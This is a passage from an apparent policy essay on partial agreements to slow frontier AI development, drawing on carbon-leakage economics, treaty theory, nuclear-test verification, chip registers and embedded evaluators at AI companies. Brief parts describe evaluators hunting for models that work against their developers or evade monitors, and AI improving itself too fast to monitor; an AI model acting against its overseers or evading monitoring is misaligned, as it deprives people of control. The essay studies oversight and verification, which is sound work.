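L = (1 − θ)ψ / ((1 − θ)ψ + D)

Here θ is the coalition's share of the world economy, ψ is how strongly fuel producers respond to a change in price, and D is how strongly fuel users respond. When θ and D are 0.5 and ψ is 1, leakage is 20 per cent through the fuel market and 50 per cent through the goods market. If producers responded four times as strongly, the rates would be 6 and 80 per cent. Fuel-market leakage would fall because producers would cut output more readily, leaving less cheap fuel for outsiders to burn, while goods-market leakage would rise because producers could more readily expand output to supply the factories that move.

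The fuel formula matched the results of large models of the world economy better than the industry formula did. Such models usually treat other governments' climate policies as fixed, so their leakage rates leave out free riding.

### When others do less because one does more

The standard model of free riding comes from *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991). In that model, as *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) describes it, each country benefits from the total cut in emissions but pays only for its own. Each country therefore cuts emissions until one more unit would cost it more than that unit is worth to it.

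Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each value another unit of emissions cuts at 12 minus the total cut, and that each country's next unit costs as much as the number of units it has already cut. If both act selfishly, each cuts four units, for a total of eight. If one instead cuts seven out of concern for the planet, the other reduces its cut to 2.5. The total rises to 9.5, so free riding cancels half of the three extra units. In this model, free riding can never cancel all of the extra cuts, and it cancels none if the value of another unit doesn't depend on how much others have cut.

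Hoel's more worrying result is that if one country commits itself to a cut before negotiating with another, total emissions may end up higher than if both had bargained selfishly. The country that has committed itself has less to offer in the talks, and the other country loses less if the talks fail, so it can hold out for an agreement in which it does little. Lifland's plan for the United States to pause before it has a deal with China runs a similar risk, though the United States would still have something to offer if it could end the pause.

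*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (2004), a laboratory experiment, tested the version of Hoel's model without negotiations. Participants' choices changed in the direction the model predicts, although some of the changes were not statistically significant.

Other countries may also learn something from a unilateral cut. In Brandt's model, a country that has learned that cuts are cheap can prove it by making them, and others then cut more too. In a later version (Brandt 2013), other countries learn from the cut that the damage is worse than they thought. An AI company that stopped development after seeing something alarming in its own models would send the same kind of signal. But the country that moves first is likely to be the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it will tend to be disappointed.

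With AI, a coalition's restraint might give outsiders more reason to take precautions, the reverse of free riding. Suppose an outsider values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 and can lower its own chance of causing one by ten percentage points. If the coalition has a 40 per cent chance of causing one anyway, this precaution is worth only 6 to the outsider, because four times out of ten it would make no difference. If the coalition stops, the precaution is worth 10. Rivals in Gan's model have a similar reason to slow down.

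### Why voluntary treaties tend to be small

Scott Barrett (1994) studied which states would join an environmental treaty when nobody can force them to. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) report in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that Barrett and others found that typically only two or three countries would join.

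In a simple model with ten identical countries, each unit of emissions cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so each cuts three units in a treaty of three and ten units in a treaty of ten.

| Members | Total cut | Value to each member | Value to a member that leaves |
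|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each of the ten countries gets 9.5, and all of them would be much better off with a full treaty. But any one of them would gain 31.5 by leaving while the others stayed in. Members keep leaving until three remain, and the total cut is then 16 units out of a possible 100.

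Barrett found that a treaty could keep many members if cooperation offered little benefit. Treaties are therefore usually small or shallow, and Finus (2004) notes in *Modesty pays* that stable coalitions do only marginally better than no agreement. The outsiders in the example don't increase their emissions, however, so the treaty does a little good and no harm.

The prospects for cooperation improve when countries differ and can pay one another. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applies a model with both features to 12 spacefaring nations that could remove old satellites from orbit. The best stable coalition consisted of the three nations that launched most and the three that launched least, and it achieved 46 per cent of what all 12 could have achieved together.

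The model's limit of two or three members is less discouraging for frontier AI than for climate, because the United States and China do most frontier AI development. The limit would be more worrying if many states later became able to build frontier AI and each preferred to leave the restraint to others.

### What the forecasts say

Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, compared several models of the world economy using the same data. In each, a coalition of developed countries cut world emissions by 10 per cent. Leakage was between 5 and 19 per cent, with a mean of 12.

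This is close to earlier forecasts of leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. The IPCC's 2007 report describes forecasts by Paltsev and by Kuik and Gerlagh, both with central estimates of about 11 per cent. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. Forecasts in the 1990s ranged from almost zero to 70 per cent, and an earlier IPCC report suggested that they had converged partly because modellers had adopted similar assumptions and data.

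Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, changed those assumptions and got leakage rates as high as 130 per cent, which would mean that climate policy raises world emissions. In that model, a few large companies dominate each energy-intensive industry, their costs per unit fall as they produce more, and customers don't care which country a product comes from. As a result, once production starts to move to countries without the policy, almost all of it moves.

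Leakage can exceed 100 per cent if producers outside the agreement emit more for the same output. If a steel mill that emitted 100 tonnes closes, and the foreign mill that replaces it emits 130, the leakage rate is 130 per cent even though the world makes no more steel.

Gerlagh and Kuik consider these assumptions extreme. Transport costs, differences between products and local market conditions favour producing near the customer. The IPCC adds that energy-intensive traded industries accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and that governments tend to exempt or protect these industries before they relocate.

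The widest survey is *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026). Emissions trading systems require companies to hold an allowance for every tonne they emit and let them trade allowances.

| Forecasts | Leakage rate (per cent) | Range (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Paltsev, Kyoto Protocol | 10.5 | 5 to 15 |
| Kuik and Gerlagh, Kyoto-style limits | 11 | 6 to 17 |
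| Babiker, Kyoto Protocol | – | 25 to 130 |
| Böhringer and colleagues, 10 per cent cut in world emissions | 12 | 5 to 19 |
| Chen and colleagues, 25 studies of emissions trading | 27 | −8 to 90 |

The mean in Chen and colleagues' survey is higher partly because it includes narrower models of single industries and of electricity. They also found that the forecast leakage rate is almost five percentage points lower when a scheme covers an additional 10 per cent of world emissions. In one study they cite, leakage through industrial competition fell from 28 to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's effort.

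### What happened under real carbon prices

The European Union opened its Emissions Trading System in 2005. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) compared 261 multinationals regulated under the system with 861 that were not. If the regulated companies had moved production abroad, the European share of their emissions should have fallen more than it did at the other companies. The study found no sign of this between 2007 and 2014 and could rule out a leakage rate above 14 per cent. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. But the study could not detect production that a European company lost to a foreign competitor.

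Studies of trade have found mixed evidence of carbon leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of it. Wang and Kuusi, using newer data in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, found that the system had raised the carbon content of imports somewhat. The OECD's *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* covers aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries and estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13 per cent of domestic emissions cuts.

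The strongest contrary evidence comes from Africa. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) estimates emissions around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of multinationals with operations in Europe. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions around French-owned sites rose by about 2.4 per cent more than around German-owned ones. Companies more exposed to European carbon prices also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment did not change. This is good evidence that some activity moved, but it doesn't give a leakage rate, because 2.4 per cent of a small African plant's emissions may be a tiny fraction of what its owner cut in France.

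Chen and colleagues pooled the studies they trusted most and found a clear effect on investment, but no significant effect on trade in goods or on emissions that companies shifted between their own sites. Since a new factory runs for decades, the investment effect might be the beginning of leakage that the other studies were done too early to detect.

Emissions from electricity have leaked more readily than emissions from goods. When several north-eastern American states put a price on carbon from power stations, their utilities responded by importing power from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states. They didn't have to build or move anything, because the transmission lines already existed. One forecast put leakage from a similar scheme in California at 45 per cent.

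### Why the forecasts and the measurements differ

Part of the difference comes from what researchers can measure. A study that compares regulated companies with unregulated ones cannot detect the effect of a fall in the world price of fuel, because cheaper fuel benefits both groups. In many models, that fall in price is the main cause of leakage. The low European figures are therefore good evidence about whether industry relocates, but poor evidence about total leakage.

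The policies also differed. Most studies of the European system cover years when vulnerable industries received generous free allowances, which protected them from much of the cost. Prices were also modest in those years. The European Commission reports an average of around €80 a tonne in 2022 and 2023, but most of the periods studied ended before then. Low prices don't guarantee low leakage, however. China's regional pilot schemes charged only about $5 a tonne, and companies there still moved investment and emissions to places outside the schemes.

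Many models of leakage assume that capital can't cross borders, which excludes the investment effect. Modelers also use historical data to estimate how easily trade shifts, and those data may be a poor guide to a policy much stricter than any in the past.

### How leakage can be negative

Baylis, Fullerton and Karney showed in 2014 that a carbon price can reduce emissions even where it doesn't apply. A company that has to pay for carbon may switch to equipment that uses less fuel, which takes capital and workers. If customers keep buying its product, the company draws these from the rest of the economy, where other companies then produce and emit less. Chen and colleagues call this the "abatement resource effect".

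The effect depends on companies being able to replace fuel easily and on customers being slow to buy less. If demand falls sharply instead, the regulated company shrinks and releases capital and workers to the rest of the economy. Winchester and Rausch argue that the effect also depends on how fuel producers respond to price changes.

The same distinction is another reason to expect less leakage from pacing than from a halt, because a company that moves its chips and researchers into safety work still needs them and might hire more.

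Technology can also spread the benefits of restraint abroad. Gerlagh and Kuik found that leakage turned negative once outsiders copied even a moderate amount of the energy-saving technology that climate policy had encouraged. Better alignment methods could spread in the same way. But while energy-saving technology normally reduces fuel use, better alignment methods might also make models more useful and so encourage outsiders to go faster.

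### The Montreal Protocol and trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its negotiators expected that factories might move to countries that didn't join, so they used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of non-parties' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. Non-parties that could show they were following the treaty's rules were exempt.

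These restrictions address both leakage and free riding. A CFC factory that moved to a non-party would lose its customers in member states. In the ten-country example, a state would gain 31.5 by leaving the full treaty, so losing trade worth more than that would persuade it to stay. The threat also strengthens as membership grows, because an outsider has fewer countries to trade with. The protocol didn't take effect until at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the restrictions mattered from the start.

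In 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Barrett credits much of this to the protocol's trade restrictions. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, is the usual example of a state that joined because of the restrictions. Other states had different reasons. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. Because almost every state joined, members rarely had to use the trade restrictions, and nobody can say how many states would have joined without them.

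For AI, the nearest equivalents are refusing to sell chips to outsiders and refusing to buy AI services from them. Chip restrictions could hurt a newcomer badly. But CFCs were a minor input that companies learned to replace within a few years, while frontier AI has no substitute in sight. A state that expected AI to transform its economy or its army might accept a large loss of trade to stay out of the agreement.

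### Europe's border charge

The European Union has chosen a milder measure, a charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods. Charging began in January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. The charge will gradually replace the free allowances that have protected European producers.

In Böhringer and colleagues' comparison, border charges cut average leakage from 12 to 8 per cent and the fall in the coalition's energy-intensive production from 2.8 to 1 per cent. They do little to reduce leakage through fuel prices, and they shift costs to outsiders. Without border charges, the coalition loses three times as much income as everyone else, but with them the losses are equal. Böhringer and colleagues warn that this could push outsiders to cooperate or start a trade war.

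It is too early to tell whether the European charge has reduced leakage. Importers don't have to start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, and in 2026 European producers lose only 2.5 per cent of the free allowances that the charge will replace.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that the charge does not help European companies competing in other countries, where their rivals pay no carbon price. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2026), assessed four remedies for this problem and found none clearly best. Rebates and extra free allowances would protect exporters quickly but weaken their reason to cut emissions, while paying for cleaner factories would cost more. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, wants free allowances to last well beyond 2034.

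A coalition that slowed its AI companies would have the same difficulty. It could keep foreign models out of its own market, but companies elsewhere could still buy the outsider's faster-improving models, and the revenue would help pay for the outsider's next one.

### What carbon leakage can tell us about AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and the harm accumulates, so leakage of 12 per cent leaves 88 per cent of the benefit of a coalition's cuts. If AI risk accumulated in the same way, outsiders would have to be more than eight times as dangerous as the coalition before leakage at that rate did net harm. But if the first dangerous system decides the outcome, the harm from leakage also depends on the size of the coalition's lead. Suppose a six-month pause speeds up an outsider by 12 per cent of its length, about three weeks. Those three weeks are unimportant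 if the coalition still has a lead of several months, but might be disastrous if its lead is two weeks.

AI would not necessarily leak at the same rate as carbon. Chips are the equivalent of fuel, and the world's supply of advanced chips can hardly change in the short run. In Gerlagh and Kuik's fuel formula, leakage reaches 100 per cent when supply doesn't respond to price at all, because outsiders take every unit that the coalition gives up. Export controls can prevent this by splitting the market, and coalition companies can prevent it by using their chips to serve customers or do safety research. Without either, the leakage of rented computing power would probably resemble that of American electricity more than that of European steel.

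Babiker's assumptions also fit frontier AI better than steel. A few large companies dominate the industry, and a model that has cost billions to train costs little to copy and sell to more customers. Customers can switch suppliers easily, with no transport costs. If a halt closed the leading companies, much of their business could go to an outsider quite quickly. Whether frontier development followed would depend mainly on whether the outsider could get enough chips.

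## What a leaky agreement adds to verification

Governments are unlikely to sign a wider agreement on frontier AI unless they can check that the other signatories comply. A partial agreement could let a smaller group build the means of checking first, a benefit that leakage rates don't measure. It might therefore be worth having even if it did slight harm at first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leakage makes a partial agreement raise total risk by one percentage point, and that a worldwide agreement would lower it by 20 points. The partial agreement offsets that increase if it raises the chance of a worldwide agreement by five percentage points. Any gain from verification tools that companies and governments would have built anyway doesn't count towards those five points.

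### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei's plan gives outside evaluators employee-like access. He calls these embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started on these terms.

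*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

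Redaction can still remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR about what was removed, which a rival government probably wouldn't do.

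OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI on the other two assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limit |
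|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | A team spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | First phase covers one large training run |
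| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

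All this work concerns how models behave and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. To verify pacing, evaluators would have to check when training runs start, how a company divides its computing power, and whether its researchers use a new model during a waiting period. METR's team at Anthropic could probably see most of this. Transluce's terms would be a serious obstacle, because a waiting period applies to the same internal models that Transluce can't publish about.

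### Chips, data centres and incidents

The other tools are mostly still proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the main companies in the chip supply chain register their factories with a central verifier. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras in data centres to make sure nobody removes, adds or alters chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Their plan relies on chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been used for. Each major bloc would keep an inspector in the factories, and testers would examine a random sample of finished devices. If they sample a fraction p of the devices, and somebody has tampered with n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

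1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, their chance of picking at least one compromised device is about 10 per cent when there are 100 of them, 63 per cent when there are 1,000 and 95 per cent when there are 3,000. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so inspectors would very likely sample at least one compromised chip if a state tampered with enough of them for a secret training run. Sampling is much less effective against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to extract a finished model.

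In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a challenge, up to 20 times a year. But each challenge would first need consensus approval from the Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. Each would also run its own verification, with access to all the information that the treaty's technical body collected.

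Incident reporting has progressed further, because the United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for it. By using the channel, each government could learn which incidents the other considers serious. The channel won't reveal incidents that a company has missed or concealed, which is one reason to also have evaluators inside companies. METR will publish its own assessments of incidents at Anthropic.

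Trained inspectors are scarce. Scher and colleagues want governments to start funding pilot projects now, for instance with satellite data. Embedded evaluators may have the most relevant experience, but METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only six members each. Some of their working methods could spread more easily than their staff. Transluce, for example, will document its conditions under a common standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

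### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues also describe how the two powers might work up to a halt. They call it a hypothetical path, not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, give each other notice of major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but leave out weights and algorithms.
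3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and the other problems that superintelligence would bring.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The dialogue and the incident channel belong to the first two stages. Neither government has publicly agreed to report its systems or training runs to the other.

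The stages before the fourth don't require anyone to slow down, so they can't cause leakage. This weakens the case for accepting a leaky agreement to get verification, since much of the verification could come first. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, likewise recommend that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, before agreeing to use it. They think even people who see no need for a halt should want to be able to order one.

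Preparing first is risky if it takes too long. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips may spread more widely, and that AI may come to improve itself too quickly for anyone to monitor. Each year of preparation makes both more likely.

### Seismic monitoring, 1958 to 1996

Nuclear testing is the fullest example of verification that grew alongside a partial ban. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record. Distinguishing the explosion from an earthquake is harder. Explosions push outwards in all directions, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault and produce stronger surface waves for their size.

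In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts. Within months, new American tests showed that the experts had overestimated how well the network would work. Physicists calculated that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States responded with a big research programme, Vela Uniform, and from 1961 installed standard seismometers at about 120 stations in some 60 countries, though not in the Soviet Union or China.

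The 1963 treaty left out underground tests largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered two or three. The treaty helped to sustain research on seismic monitoring that had already begun. American military chiefs made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the treaty, and hundreds of underground tests gave seismologists signals to study.

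In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration later accused Moscow of probable violations, partly because seismic waves from the Soviet test site lost less energy as they travelled than waves from Nevada, which made Soviet bombs look bigger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with much stronger rules for checking compliance.

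Scientists from many countries began meeting in Geneva in 1976 to work out how to share seismic data. Their trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995 led to the network that now monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

| Year | What experts estimated | Explosive yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Smallest underground test the proposed Geneva network could identify | About 5 kilotons |
| 1959 | The same, after new American tests | About 20 kilotons |
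| 1988 | Size above which the United States could monitor Soviet tests with high confidence, even if Moscow tried to hide them | 10 kilotons |
| 2012 | Smallest test without muffling that the 1996 treaty's network would probably detect | Well below 1 kiloton |

These limits aren't strictly comparable, because detecting an explosion is easier than identifying one that somebody has tried to hide, but the improvement is still very large. In 2006 the unfinished network recorded a North Korean test of less than a kiloton, although North Korea had never signed the treaty.

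The case supports only part of the argument. Members of the 1963 treaty did develop much better monitoring, and negotiators of the later treaties used it. But a ban on all tests came only 33 years later, in 1996. By then governments could check compliance with a full ban quite well, but some still didn't want one, and the ban has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not.

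### What members' inspectors can't see

Seismometers outside France and China could record their nuclear tests whether or not they had signed a treaty. An AI training run produces no comparable signal. Evaluators at Anthropic and inspectors in Texas would learn nothing directly about a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

A chip register would be more useful, provided the chip-producing states belonged to the coalition. It could record how many advanced chips those states sold to each outsider, which would give a rough estimate of how large the outsider's training runs could be. The estimate would miss smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and China's own production.

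Members would depend on their intelligence services for whatever the agreement's own verification doesn't cover. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers surveillance of non-parties but doesn't require it, because they expect states to watch anyone who might build a superintelligence. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers. Experience with members' data centres could help analysts recognise data centres elsewhere from their buildings and power supplies.

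### False assurance

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, and because METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. If governments mistook such an arrangement for proper supervision, they might allow development that they would otherwise have stopped.

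METR's record is better than this suggests, at least on candour. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support this conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Evaluators who publish this kind of criticism, and say what they weren't allowed to see, are less likely to give false assurance, though they can't make a company change course.

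A weak agreement can also make it easier for companies to do less. Basu summed up part of the White House accord's message as "police yourselves". OpenAI presented its four assessors as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the promise, but also welcomes the assessor programme because nobody had forced the company to set it up.

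The partial test ban of 1963 removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and pressure for a full ban faded. The United States carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it. We can't know whether a full ban would have come sooner without the partial one, because the dispute over inspections was also blocking one.

### When knowing more speeds up a race

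In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness makes a decisive race more dangerous, because rivals cut their precautions when they learn that they are close. The yearly reports in MIRI's second stage would show each side what the other's systems could do while neither had agreed to slow down. Verification can also give a rival useful technical information. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

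Members could limit this danger by checking compliance without revealing how capable their models are. An inspector can confirm that a training run stayed below a ceiling on computing power without knowing how good the resulting model is. This works less well for pacing, where evaluators may have to judge how capable a new model is and how fast research is moving. They could publish only their conclusions, but each government would then have to trust them, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American non-profit.

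### What would exist without an agreement

Most of the verification that exists today came about without an agreement to restrain anyone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February 2026, seven months before the accord. Anthropic also promised embedded evaluators before the accord, and Amodei now wants American law to require them, which Congress could do alone. The accord may have helped bring in OpenAI, but it barely restrains development, so it is little evidence that building verification requires restraint.

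Governments also have their own reasons to track chips, since they can't enforce export controls without knowing where the chips go. National research programmes likewise did much of the work in seismology before the 1996 treaty. The Geneva scientists started working out how to share data in 1976 and held their first trial in 1984.

An agreement adds most to verification where inspectors need another state's permission to enter. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which neither could have done without the other's consent. American inspectors will not enter a Chinese data centre without a deal either. That deal need not limit AI development, since the 1988 measurements were a joint experiment. But a state has more reason to accept inspectors if the other side agrees to some restraint in return.

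If this is right, the benefit depends heavily on who the members are. A coalition of democracies could practise inspections and agree on a chip register, but its inspectors would mostly be working among allies. In an agreement between the United States and China, the two would have to develop methods that work when each side expects the other to cheat, and a worldwide agreement would need the same methods.

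In the invented example, suppose that verification built under a partial agreement makes a worldwide agreement eight percentage points more likely, but that six of those points would have come anyway. The remaining two points reduce risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the one point that leakage added.

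## Bringing outsiders in and making restraint conditional

How much an agreement leaks depends partly on its terms. Its drafters can, for example, delay its start until particular states have joined, or let members speed up again when an outsider gets close to catching up. They can also put states that stay out at a disadvantage, although measures that hold an outsider back may make it less willing to join.

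### Starting only when named states have joined

A treaty can delay its limits until the states it names have ratified it. Nothing leaks before then, because nobody has slowed down. After that, development can't leak to those states, because they have accepted the same limits. The obvious states to name are the United States and China, since Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement would be viable without both.

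Taiwan would be harder to name in an agreement, although it produces most of the world's AI chips. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI.

The drawback of requiring named states to ratify an agreement before it takes effect is that each of them gets a veto. If each has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, an agreement that needs two of them has a 64 per cent chance of taking effect, and one that needs five has a 33 per cent chance. The 1996 nuclear test ban has not taken effect after 30 years because some of the states on its list have not ratified it. Companies might also rush to finish large training runs before the limits began.

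### Loosening the limits when an outsider gets close

A trigger clause lets members speed up again if an outsider narrows their lead to a set size. This limits how long the lead can keep shrinking. It may also reduce leakage, because a company that might soon resume work has a reason to keep its engineers and chips.

In the earlier invented example, the coalition would finish in month 24 and the outsider in month 32 if nobody slowed down. The risk was 20 per cent if the coalition finished first and 40 per cent if the outsider did, minus one percentage point for each month after month 24 that the first of them finished. The worst result, a 35 per cent risk, came from a 6-month slowdown in which the outsider gained three months and finished first.

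Suppose that the coalition takes its slowdown as a complete pause at the start, and that the outsider makes one and a half months of progress in each month of the pause. After m months, the coalition's lead is

8 − 1.5m

A clause that ends the pause when the lead falls to two months would end it after four months. The coalition would then finish in month 28 and the outsider in month 30.

| Case | Length of pause | Coalition arrives | Outsider arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
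|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | None | Month 24 | Month 32 | 20% |
| Leakage, no trigger | 6 months | Month 30 | Month 29 | 35% |
| Leakage, trigger at two months | 4 months | Month 28 | Month 30 | 16% |
| Same trigger, outsider's progress seen two months late | 6 months | Month 30 | Month 29 | 35% |
| No leakage, no trigger | 12 months | Month 36 | Month 32 | 32% |
| No leakage, trigger at two months | 6 months | Month 30 | Month 32 | 14% |

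The trigger removes the worst outcome only if the coalition can see what the outsider is doing. A two-month delay in noticing is enough to bring back the full 35 per cent. If leakage of this size were certain, a pause with the trigger would be better than no agreement only if the coalition had more than about a 79 per cent chance of noticing in time. At worst, a false alarm makes the coalition resume immediately and face the same 20 per cent as without an agreement, which leaves it four points worse off, compared with 19 points if it misses real leakage. The clause should therefore err towards ending the pause early.

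The example also assumes that the outsider returns to its old speed when the coalition resumes, but engineers who have moved abroad may not come home. If the outsider stayed more than about 8 per cent above its old speed, it would still finish first, so a coalition that expected lasting leakage would need a margin of more than two months.

Gan gives a reason to measure the distance in time instead of test scores. In Gan's model of two rival powers, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But chips keep accumulating while both sides pause, so after a 24-month pause, a follower that secretly resumed work could close the same capability gap in 5.7 months. A trigger fixed to a gap in scores would therefore give less warning every year.

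Members need this time to respond to one another as well as to outsiders. In Gan's main example, an agreement between the two powers is worth its monitoring costs only while the leader would have at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. That condition holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than either period. Gan's figures depend on assumed national payoffs, so the direction of these effects is more believable than the exact durations.

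In the same model, one-sided restraint can cause the harm that a trigger is meant to prevent. If the leader adopts a waiting period before using new models for research, or a monthly limit on risk, while the follower races, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls but the worldwide chance rises. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. No engineers or chips move between the countries in this model, so catch-up alone can make such restraint harmful. Amodei's waiting period could therefore raise the worldwide risk if China keeps racing and the law doesn't let American companies respond.

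### Exaggerating a rival's progress

Under a trigger clause, anyone who wants to resume development has an incentive to claim that a rival is close. Such claims are easy to support because the available measures disagree. Kimi K3, for example, was less than two months behind on one index and more than four on another, so a clause that ended a pause when a rival came within three months would have taken effect on the first index but not the second.

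Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. Vagle compares this fear to the mistaken American estimates that set off a missile race in the late 1950s. A false alarm about AI could do similar damage if it made the coalition race harder than it would have without an agreement. But an alarm may also be correct, and China has sometimes caught up faster in particular skills, such as attacking software, than the general indexes suggested.

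The parties could reduce the temptation by choosing the tests and the evaluators before anyone has an interest in the result. They could also loosen the limits in steps, so that one disputed score wouldn't end the whole pause. Neither measure helps much if the outsider keeps its best model secret, which it would have a reason to do if it knew the trigger. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be tempted to exaggerate the other's cheating for the same reason.

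### Chips and models for members

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states that join can use AI chips under supervision and run existing models on them. Members deny AI chips to states that stay out and may act against those states' AI projects.

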